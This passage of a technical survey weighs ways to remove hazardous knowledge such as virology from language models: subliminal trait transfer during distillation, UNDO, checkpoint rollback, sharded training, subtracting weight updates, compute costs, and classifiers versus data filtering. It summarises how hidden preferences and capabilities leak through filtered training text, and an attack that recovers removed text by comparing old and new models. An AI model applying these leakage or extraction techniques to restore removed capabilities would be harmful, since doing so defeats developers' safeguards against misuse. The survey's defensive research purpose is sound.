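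$$\delta^\top\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This argument does not depend on what the text is about. A student that copies the teacher's numbers moves towards the teacher's weights, which also produce the teacher's preference for owls. The calculation assumes that the two models are very close, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but does not predict its size. It also gives no reason to expect a student that starts from unrelated weights to move in the same direction as the teacher.

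### How much a shared start matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later experiments found some transfer between different models, though usually much less. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models that share some parts of their history but not others. They trained students on numbers from a teacher biased toward an animal and compared them with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of runs in which the student preferred the animal more than any control did. It also gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points, among those runs.

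| Teacher and student share | Pythia: runs above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: runs above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

When two Pythia models or two OLMo models share data, they read the same corpus. The Pythia models also read it in the same order.

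Hidden knowledge can therefore pass between models that do not share an initialisation, and sharing one does not always help. In OLMo, transfer was no stronger between models that shared only their initial weights than between models that shared nothing. It was by far the strongest between copies of one fully trained model. That case is much closer to UNDO than to a student with random weights.

A developer who trains a fresh student can still take the easy precaution of drawing new random weights. If the original training code always starts from the same weights, reusing it would give the student the teacher's initialisation. Tang and colleagues found a similar mistake in some published Pythia models, which were released as having different initial weights but had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

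Sharing a model with the teacher did not consistently help the preference pass when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as they do in unlearn-then-distill. In this version of the experiment, the student wrote ordinary text, filters removed text that mentioned the animal, and the student then copied the teacher's probabilities at each position. The preference passed between models with different initial weights and different pretraining data. It also passed in 26 of 30 pairings that included models of different sizes and families.

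Much of the transfer seems to have passed through the probabilities of animal words. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the loss. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. A similar change left almost no transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. This looks like the leak in Foote's example, where the predictions themselves contain the information, and fresh weights do not protect against it. A developer could check for this leak by measuring how much probability the unlearned teacher gives to target-domain words in harmless text.

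Leakage may also depend on how long the student trains. Well-trained Pythia teachers passed almost nothing to a student taken from step 2,000 of its own pretraining, but students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire the preference. A student with random weights might likewise be hard to influence at first and easier to influence later in distillation, although no experiment has tested this. If that happens, the short runs in the Korean and arithmetic experiments would understate the leakage in a full-sized model.

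### Can a capability pass this way?

Liking owls is much simpler than knowing virology, but capabilities can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as the teacher and trained it to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. No pretraining text could have contained this skill, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. They then trained a copy of the original Qwen model on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to unrelated questions.

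The copy explained 38% of the variation when it learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. It explained none when it learned only from the words the teacher wrote, although it learned to answer in the right format. Transfer was weaker with two other random networks.

Training on written text alone strengthened a skill that the student already had in part. The same base model counted the letters in a list of words correctly 27.3% of the time before training, and 59.8% of the time after training on 11,000 unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95.2%. Distilling from generated text alone should therefore leak less than distilling from probabilities, but a student that starts with some trace of the target might still regain part of it.

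*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that text on a wide range of subjects can also carry a preference from one model to a different one. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on one such case, in which a teacher answered ordinary questions and a filter removed any answer that hinted at the teacher's preference. The remaining answers still contained subtle signs of it, which people could often spot. A developer who uses an unlearned model to generate a student's training text should not expect a filter to catch everything either.

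All of these teachers displayed the trait when asked. An unlearned teacher has a capability in its weights but does not display it, and it is unclear whether a student would acquire that capability by training on unrelated text from the teacher.

### A student made from a damaged copy

The calculation for subliminal learning suggests a specific risk for UNDO. From the formula for the student's starting weights, the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's is

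$$\theta_{\text{suppressed}} - \theta_{\text{perturbed}} = \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{suppressed}} - \beta N).$$

As the student learns to copy the teacher, it may move back towards the teacher's weights, where the hidden knowledge is. Distillation could then rebuild some of what the damage removed, even if the training text is harmless. This is an inference, and no published experiment tests it.

The effect may not be large, for two reasons. The calculation holds only for small differences, so it fits an $\alpha$ of 0.1 much better than the 0.6 that Lee and colleagues used in their main comparison. Training also rebuilds only what affects the outputs on the distillation text, as the term $J\Delta$ shows. If unlearning has completely cut the hidden knowledge off from the outputs, imitation does not push the student to rebuild that knowledge or to remove whatever survived the damage.

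The closest experiment on noise is in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), which added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Hadley and Gultepe think that a trait passes through accidental connections that the two models share, and that noise creates more of them. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which should make the two models share fewer connections. If this explanation is right, noise in the student would reduce the transfer of hidden knowledge, and the version of UNDO tested on Gemma-2-2B would be the most vulnerable to it, because that version shrank the weights without adding noise.

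At the strongest settings, the small UNDO models resisted fine-tuning as well as models trained on filtered data, so leakage from all sources together must have been small. At weaker settings they relearned faster, and the results cannot show whether the knowledge had survived the damage or returned during distillation.

### How to detect a leak

A test for leakage has to compare the student's relearning curve with an oracle's. The two models need the same architecture and a similar amount of training on the material to be kept, and both should face the same attack. If the student regains the target faster than the oracle learns it, knowledge probably leaked. The student's final score alone is weak evidence of leakage, because an oracle can score well too. According to Lee, the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50% under his team's attack.

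Comparing different students with the oracle could also show where the leak came from:

| Student starts from | Teacher | Likely source of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Oracle | Distillation text |
| Random weights | Unlearned model | Text or the teacher's predictions |
| Damaged copy of the unlearned model | Oracle | Text or knowledge that survived the damage |
| Damaged copy of the unlearned model | Unlearned model | Any of these, or weights rebuilt by imitation |

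Lee and colleagues ran every combination except a damaged copy taught by the oracle. If that student relearned more slowly than an equally damaged copy taught by the unlearned model, the unlearned teacher must have passed something on. Comparing the two students that started from random weights would then show how much of this the teacher's predictions could explain. Running all four combinations requires an oracle, so the test is practical only in small models. It would be most informative for a target such as virology within biology, because harmless biology text gives the teacher's predictions many more chances to reveal knowledge of virology than English text gave them to reveal knowledge of Korean.

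## Can a developer go back to an earlier checkpoint?

A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but this saves much work only if the target data entered training late. Continuing on filtered data from a checkpoint saved before the first target document gives a model that never trained on the domain. Most broad domains appear in web text from the start of pretraining, so for them there is no useful checkpoint to return to.

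### The order of the data

To roll back, the developer finds the first target document in the training record, restores the last weights saved before the model trained on it, filters the remaining corpus and resumes training. The developer also has to repeat later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions. The new model should resist relearning the domain through fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data from the beginning, and it is just as exposed to target text that the filter misses.

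O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. If the target appeared only in the final stage, a developer would have to redo that whole stage, about 9% of the run, whether the target was a hundred documents or half of the stage's text.

Now suppose that $n$ target documents are scattered at random over the whole run. They divide it into $n+1$ stretches of equal expected length, so the first document should appear after a fraction $1/(n+1)$ of the run. The developer then expects to redo

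$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the training. One document costs half the run on average, and a hundred cost 99%. So a hundred scattered documents can cost far more to remove than billions of tokens of target text that all came at the end.

A real domain has far more than a hundred documents. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about one document in twelve from the main corpus, so the first of these would appear after roughly 15,000 tokens of training. Even if only 1% of the corpus truly belonged to the target domain, the first such document would appear after about 120,000 tokens. A single step of large-scale pretraining often processes more text than that.

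In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) measured how much training different deletions require. He trained a finished 160-million-parameter Pythia model for another 1,266 steps, saving a checkpoint every 250 steps, and then deleted some of the 20,256 training records.

| Records deleted | Position in the run | Restart from step | Steps to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 0 | 100% |
| 203 | Middle | 250 | 80.3% |
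| 203 | Late | 750 | 40.8% |
| 1,013 | Random | 0 | 100% |

The smallest deletion took as long as the largest. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, removing a random 5% of the records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original run.

X's restarted runs matched, bit for bit, a separate run that left out the same records. This required a log, made during the original training, of the data order, random seeds and learning rates. The log for the larger model was only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Removing a domain is easier because it doesn't require an exact match, but the developer still needs a record of which text the model saw when.

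A developer could prepare for removal by training on all the target text last and saving a checkpoint just before that text begins. This requires labelling the corpus in advance, and the saved checkpoint would already be a model trained on filtered data. The approach makes sense for a developer who wants one model with the domain and one without.

### Late data are harder to unlearn

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint requires the least retraining when the unwanted data came last, which is also when some unlearning methods are least effective. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders. They then tried to unlearn one dataset, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Gradient ascent and NPO had the least effect in all five models when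 this dataset came last. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the dataset came first, but only 2.9 when it came last. A variant of NPO called SimNPO showed the same pattern in three of the five models.

These experiments removed a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about a domain learned in pretraining. They also measured only how fast the refusals became less likely, not how easily an attacker could restore them. Still, they suggest that a developer who added a medical dataset in the last stage of training should consider rolling back to an earlier checkpoint before trying unlearning.

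Yu and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that unlearning cannot always reproduce retraining if it uses only the forget set. Take two models trained on the same data in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between their weights. If both then unlearn the same $k$ examples $X$ by gradient ascent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = \Big(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\Big)^{t} \Delta_0.$$

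The correct answers in the forget set cancel out of the difference between the two models because both use the same ones. Any part of that difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially, so the two models cannot both stay close to the same retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, as most attempts to remove a domain do. Rollback avoids the problem because it starts from a state the model passed through.

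### Training in shards

Some developers could reduce the compute needed for later deletions by training several models instead of one. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed a way to do this called SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote for each answer. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

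The developer also divides each shard into slices and trains the model on one slice, then on two, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. Retraining can therefore start from the checkpoint saved before the slice with the deleted document was added. For a single deletion, slicing makes retraining up to 1.5 times as fast on average, in addition to the speedup from sharding.

With $S$ shards and $n$ deletions at random, the expected share of the data in shards that need retraining is

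$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{S}\Big)^{n}.$$

The table compares this with rollback in a single model, ignoring slices:

| Documents to remove | Run to redo after rollback | Data to retrain on with 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 60 | 98% | 95% |

Sharding helps a lot with a few deletions, but the advantage is nearly gone at three deletions per shard. Bourtoule and colleagues found about the same limit in their experiments. They considered it acceptable because they expected privacy requests to affect only about one record in a million. A domain such as medicine would appear many times in every shard, so every shard's model would need retraining.

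The method also lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. On simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points when there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's first five guesses) fell by an average of 16 points from 92.9%. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes reduced the drop to about 12 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data made the drop much smaller, but any target knowledge in that model would remain after every deletion.

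Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records most likely to be deleted into a few shards. A developer could, for example, put all the virology in one shard and later discard that shard's model without retraining. But this again requires labelling the corpus before training. Roland and colleagues' removable modules use such labels more efficiently, since the rest of the network can learn from all the other data.

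### When no clean checkpoint exists

Some methods use an old checkpoint even if the model had already been trained on the target data by then. In *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), the developer returns to the weights from $K$ steps before the end of training, trains for $K$ steps on the retained data and adds random noise to the weights. The original training uses the whole dataset at every step, so the target data has influenced every checkpoint. The noise is meant to hide what remains of that influence.

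If nobody saved the checkpoint, *Rewind-to-Delete* reconstructs it by running the training steps backwards. An ordinary step moves the weights from $x$ to $\theta = x - \eta\nabla f(x)$, where $f$ is the training loss. To undo it, the method solves

$$x = \arg\min_{x'} \Big\{ -f(x') + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\lVert x' - \theta \rVert^2 \Big\}.$$

Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives the original step again. The reconstruction uses the full training data, so it would take a lot of compute for a language model. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) adapts rewinding to training on random batches, which is closer to how developers train large models, but this version needs a saved checkpoint.

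These methods serve the privacy goal, where the influence of a few records may be small enough for noise to hide. If the target is a whole domain, the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end of training may contain nearly as much knowledge of it as the final model. Adding enough noise to hide the domain's influence would probably ruin the model.

### Subtracting the effect of the target data

An old checkpoint can also help to estimate what the target data did to the weights. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call their method model state arithmetic. They take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the model saw the target and fine-tune it on the forget set, which gives $\theta_1$. They also fine-tune $\theta_0$ on the retain set, which gives $\theta_2$. They then correct the final model $\theta_D$:

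$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_D - \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \beta(\theta_2 - \theta_0).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each correction. The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, not on how much training followed the checkpoint, so the method can take far less compute than rollback.

Rezaei and colleagues tested it on OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on about four trillion tokens before they taught it about 200 invented authors. They then removed 20 of the authors and had GPT-4o judge the model's answers. "Forgotten" is the share of questions about those 20 for which the true answer was no longer the closest match to the model's answer. "Like an untrained model" is the share for which the closest match was the answer from a model never taught about those 20. "Kept" measures knowledge of the other authors.

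| Model | Forgotten | Like an untrained model | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens | 76% | 40% | 85% |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82% | 45% | 83% |
| Checkpoint just before the authors | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |

A checkpoint from over a hundred billion tokens earlier worked about as well as one from just before the model learned about the authors, but the earliest checkpoint did much more damage. RMU removed the most targeted knowledge and preserved the most of the rest, though its answers rarely resembled those of a model that had never learned about the authors. This difference matters for privacy, but less for a developer who only wants to remove a capability. These scores also don't show whether model state arithmetic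 would withstand fine-tuning, which RMU withstands poorly.

Like rollback, the method has difficulty with a domain that appears throughout the corpus. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model about the authors, trained it on ordinary web text and then taught it about the authors again. Checkpoints from before the first exposure gave forgetting scores of 75% and 76%, compared with 67% for all later ones. Any checkpoint from before a model's first exposure to medicine would have close to random weights. Fine-tuning it on medical papers would mostly teach it English, so subtracting the change would damage much more than medical knowledge.

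### Does early knowledge fade?

A developer who cannot afford to start again might return to a checkpoint from halfway through training, filter the remaining data and hope that the model forgets what it learned earlier. Further training does cause some forgetting. Rezaei and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model about the invented authors, and its answers to questions about the 20 chosen for removal then matched the truth 95% of the time. After further training on about 20 million tokens of web text, this fell to 52%, compared with 17% for a model that had never learned about those 20. Knowledge of the other authors also faded, from 98% to 66%, because the web text did not mention them either.

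This experiment probably overstates how much of a domain would fade. The model learned about the authors in a brief round of fine-tuning, and nothing in the later text used those facts. The basics of medicine, however, help a model predict other text, so ordinary training would keep reinforcing them. Any target documents the filter missed would also reinforce them.

Knowledge that has faded may also still be in the weights, and a little fine-tuning might restore it, as it often does after unlearning. Before relying on a halfway rollback, a developer should therefore compare how quickly the rolled-back model and an oracle relearn the domain, at least at small scale.

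### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining without the target data can help an attacker recover some of the removed text, if the attacker also has the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, look for words that the old model finds more likely than the new one does, since the removed text probably caused the difference. They assume that the old model's predictions mix the new model's predictions with the pattern of the removed text, $q$:

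$$p_{\text{old}} \propto p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\, q^{\lambda}.$$

Solving for $q$, and leaving out a constant, gives

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}\big).$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, the formula exaggerates the difference between the models. The attack then picks the most likely next token under $q$, ignoring tokens to which the old model assigns very low probability.

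Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each removed sentence and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly:

| Removed text | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

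On invented medical records, access to both models raised the rate from 14% to 21%. The amount of text removed had little effect on the attack's success.

The defences tested worked poorly. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been removed made the attack only slightly less successful. Adding enough noise during retraining nearly eliminated the attack's advantage over using the old model alone, but left the retrained model barely better than it had been before fine-tuning.

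In these experiments, retraining meant repeating a short fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights. Rolling back a final training stage is similar, because the old and new models share the same training up to the checkpoint. Models from two separate pretraining runs would differ for many reasons unrelated to the removed text, so the attack might work less well on them.

Once a developer has published weights, anyone who kept a copy has a model that still contains the domain knowledge, and rollback protects only later versions. For most hazardous domains, extracting text by comparing the old and new models adds little to this risk. The comparison matters more when the exact wording is sensitive, as with patient records or an unpublished laboratory protocol. It may also work against a closed-weight model if the interface reveals token probabilities and an attacker saved the old model's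 probabilities before the developer replaced it.

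## What does each option cost?

Retraining on filtered data takes about as much compute as the original training run, since filtering adds only around 1%. Post-hoc unlearning takes a tiny fraction of that. Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one takes more compute than retraining when running the teacher is included, and UNDO may save little compute. Retraining also means repeating later training stages and safety tests. But a developer already planning to train a new model needs very little extra compute to filter its data.

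### Compute on a single scale

A model with $P$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens needs roughly $6PD$ arithmetic operations. It spends about two operations per parameter on predicting each token and about four on working out how to change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}.$$

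The measured total was higher than the estimate, at $3.14 \times 10^{22}$, mainly because some calculations were repeated to save memory. The filter took 0.83% of the measured total, or about 1.2% of the estimate.

The table uses the $6PD$ estimate for a model of this size. The figures for RMU and distillation are rough calculations that apply settings from smaller models.

| Procedure | Operations | Share of a full training run |
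|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 100% |
| Filtering the corpus with blocklist and classifier | $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.2% |
| Unlearning with RMU for 1,000 steps | $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 0.0015% |
| Repeating the last 50 billion tokens after a rollback | $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 9% |
| Distilling into a fresh student | $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 133% |
| UNDO at its strongest setting | $1.8$ to $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 80% to 107% |
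| Relearning attack on 305 million tokens | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.06% |

The RMU figure comes from Rathi and Radford, who ran 1,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192, presumably counted in tokens. They kept training well after the loss on medical text had levelled off. Lee and colleagues used only 90 steps on Gemma-2-2B, or one to two million tokens, which is about a millionth of the number Google trained it on. Even if they had tried eight learning rates, as they did for their smaller models, unlearning would have taken far less than 1% of the compute of a training run.

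Retraining takes about 1,800 times as much compute as the relearning attack, so it is worth doing only if attackers lack the data or the skill to fine-tune the model.

### The filter's share

Preparation took about 70% of the filter's compute, mostly for using Llama models to write and label documents for the classifier. Running the classifier over the corpus took the rest. The compute for that step grows with the corpus but not with the size of the model being trained, so filtering takes a smaller share of the total for larger models. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, on 14.8 trillion tokens took $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The same filter would add less than 0.1% to that.

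The filter looks more expensive when measured in time on rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, Nvidia chips (GPUs) common in AI training. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. The chips were probably idle for much of that time, which cloud providers still charge for, so a better-organised run could be much cheaper.

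Filtering individual tokens takes more work. Rathi and Radford got their token labels from the activations of a nine-billion-parameter model. They say running it over the whole corpus would have taken a prohibitive amount of compute, and it would have used more per token than training their largest model. Instead, they labelled a sample of 128,000 documents and trained a small classifier on it.

By a rough calculation, pretraining the small classifier and running it over the corpus took about 20% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a model of the size O'Brien and colleagues trained, the same classifier would add about 2.4% to the training compute. Token filtering therefore takes a larger share of compute in small-model experiments than it would in practice.

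Filtering only the later part of the corpus saves little money, because scanning takes so little of the compute, and it makes the filter much weaker. Rathi and Radford tested this in models with up to 521 million parameters and found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. Rolling a model back to a checkpoint from halfway through training and filtering from there may save money, but it risks the same loss of effectiveness.

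### Recounting distillation

Lee and colleagues' figure of 60–80% of the compute for UNDO counts only training steps, and a distillation step involves more work than an ordinary one. The student needs about $6P$ operations per token, as any model does in training, and a teacher of the same size needs another $2P$ to make its predictions. The ratio is

$$\frac{6P + 2P}{6P} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

So 60–80% of the steps would take roughly 80–107% of the operations. Lee and colleagues do not give this figure, which is only an estimate, but it suggests UNDO's strongest setting saves little or no compute compared with retraining on filtered data.

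Storing the teacher's predictions would help only if the developer used them more than once, because the teacher still has to process the text the first time. The predictions for a corpus of 550 billion tokens would also take up around 275 petabytes, because Gemma's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens and each position in the corpus needs a probability for every one of them. A developer could keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but the student would then learn from less information.

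The estimate applies best to the arithmetic experiment, where Lee and colleagues list 360 sequences per step for both pretraining and distillation. The saving for Korean is unclear because the reported details conflict. They list 400 sequences per step in pretraining and 240 in distillation. If UNDO used those smaller batches, it took only about 48–64% of the operations. But they also say the fresh Korean student made one pass through the same text in the same number of steps as the original model, which is impossible with smaller batches.

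For a fresh student, the comparison also depends on how much text a filter would have removed. In the Korean experiment, the student processed twice as many tokens as the filtered model and had a teacher running alongside it, so its training took about 2.7 times as many operations.

All these figures exclude the compute used to train the original model. A developer without that model would have to train it and then distil it, which takes more than twice the compute of training once on filtered data.

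A company that already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one will have budgeted for these costs. They can be large, because running a teacher ten times the student's size takes more than three times as much compute as training the student.

Based on Lee and colleagues' figures, a fairer test of UNDO on Gemma-2-2B would cost about $19,000 to $33,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Their run on 300 million tokens took about seven hours on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Their smaller experiments suggest using 400 to 700 billion tokens, which would take about 9,300 to 16,300 GPU-hours at the same speed. A well-funded research group could afford this. It would still lack Google's pretraining corpus, but it could find out whether longer distillation closes the gap.

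### From compute to money

One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs cost about $31,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A single $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining runs for their project. Preparing data can cost more than one such run, as it did for WMDP.

Larger models cost millions of dollars to train. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and quotes $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3. These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of computing. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek V3, close to the reported 2.8 million, but puts the cost at $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chips. Retraining one of today's leading closed models would almost certainly cost much more than any of these figures.

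Retraining a model takes much less compute than developing it did. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours used to develop the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the 8.34 million hours, and the final runs took the rest. The paper also cites an estimate by Denain and Wu (2026) that final training runs account for 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies. A developer who repeats a run with a filtered corpus already knows which settings work and can skip most of the experiments.

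### Repeating post-training

A retrained model also has to go through post-training again, the stages that teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Morrison and colleagues measured these stages for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 1,120,912 | $2.24 million |
| Further training for the reasoning model | 96,561 | $193,000 |
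| Further training for the instruction-following model | 7,128 | $14,000 |

Post-training made up about 8% of the final compute for the reasoning model and 0.6% for the instruction-following one. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the base model's figure includes a first round of training on worked reasoning. If everything after the main pretraining run (about 1.05 million hours) is counted as post-training, the reasoning model's share is at most 14%.

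This share may grow. Most of the reasoning model's post-training energy went to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, when a fixed compute budget is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These models are small, but if the trend continues, repeating post-training could become a large part of the compute needed for retraining.

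Old post-training settings may also not suit the new model. According to *Olmo 3*, the theory of post-training is poorly developed, so researchers have to run several experiments to find the best settings for a given base model. In one stage, the paper tested four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the four runs would cost about $74,000 in total.

Morrison and colleagues report that development took more than 91% of the compute at every post-training stage. In the worst case, a filtered model would need all of that development again, and post-training could take over 11 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs alone. For the reasoning model, that total is about as many GPU-hours as pretraining. But a model that lacks only virology should behave much like the original, so most of the old settings should still work.

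Post-hoc unlearning avoids nearly all of this because the developer can apply it to the finished model. A student distilled from a finished model might also keep some of what the teacher learned in post-training. Lee and colleagues did not test this, so a careful developer would plan to repeat at least part of post-training.

### Testing and delay

Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A retrained model has to go through that cycle again. The tests use a lot of compute because reasoning models write long answers. *Olmo 3* notes that evaluation takes a larger share of computing during post-training. Unlearned models need new tests too, especially in subjects close to the target.

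Retraining also takes time. O'Brien and colleagues' runs took about five days each on 128 GPUs, and post-training for Olmo 3 took about nine days. The largest models take far longer, and the chips cannot train anything else in the meantime. A developer of a closed-weight model could use an unlearned version until the retrained one is ready.

A faulty filter could force the developer to pay for the whole pretraining run again. Small trial runs reduce this risk. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the tokens takes about 1% of the compute of the full run. Such a trial would reveal major mistakes in the filter, though it could miss problems that appear only in larger models.

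### Sharing one training run

Retraining becomes much cheaper per removal if one run removes several domains. Let $C$ be the cost of a training run, $F$ the cost of one filter and $k$ the number of domains. The cost per domain is

$$\frac{C + kF}{k} = \frac{C}{k} + F.$$

With $F$ at 1.2% of $C$, removing one domain costs 101% of a training run. Removing five together costs 21% per domain, and removing 20 costs about 6% per domain. These figures assume a separate filter for every domain. A single classifier trained to recognise all of them could scan the corpus once and cost less. The figures also exclude any harm from discarding more text, and the published experiments do not report the cost of removing several domains together.

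If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, removing a domain adds only $F$ plus the cost of labels and tests. The timing of the decision can therefore matter more than the method. Adding a virology filter before a planned run adds about 1% to the cost of the run, but a developer who decides to filter a week after the run ends must pay for another run or wait for the next model.

A developer can also get two models from one run. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and training the missing material back into a copy for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main corpus, or roughly 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. Training a copy on all of that text would take about 8% of the original run's compute, so producing both models would take far less compute than two separate runs.

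## Who is in a position to choose?

Only a developer that trains its own models can choose among all the ways of removing a domain. A company that starts from someone else's finished weights can usually only unlearn or distil. A company that sends requests to a hosted model through an API cannot remove anything from it. The original developer's choice also depends on whether it plans to publish the weights, since anyone who has them can fine-tune the model and run it without the developer's safeguards.

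| Actor | What it holds | Ways to remove a domain | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with closed weights | Corpus, checkpoints, weights and compute | All | Prompts that get past the safeguards |
| Open-weight developer | The same | All before release, none for copies already downloaded | Fine-tuning on the missing data |
| Company that fine-tunes someone else's weights | Finished weights and its own data | Post-hoc unlearning | Prompts from its own users |
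| Small laboratory that can distil but not pretrain | A teacher's weights or outputs, and some compute | Unlearn-then-distill | Knowledge that leaks from the teacher |
| Company with API access only | Prompts and answers | None | Prompts from its own users |

### Filtering or classifiers for a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights private can leave the knowledge in the model and control access to it. It can run one classifier on requests and another on answers, and block whatever looks hazardous. This is more flexible than filtering the pretraining data, because the developer can retrain the classifiers after a new attack without changing the model, and can relax them for a hospital or a university laboratory. Filtering removes the knowledge for every user, and a mistake in the filter lasts until the next training run.

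But O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to make prompt attacks much less successful without stopping every one. An attack that gets through can draw a full answer from an unfiltered model but little from a filtered one. Filtering would also limit the damage if someone stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers.

Filtering can also support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. A developer can argue that its safeguards would stop misuse, or that the model is unable to do the harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence of inability. Classifiers cannot provide such evidence because they don't change what the model itself can do. That level of resistance is hard to achieve, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered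 models did not fully achieve it.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, such as a virology paper that a user pastes in, but a classifier can block the exchange. This protection matters more for agents that carry out long tasks on their own than it did for the chatbots of 2025, because an agent may save weeks of work even for someone who could find and understand all the papers.

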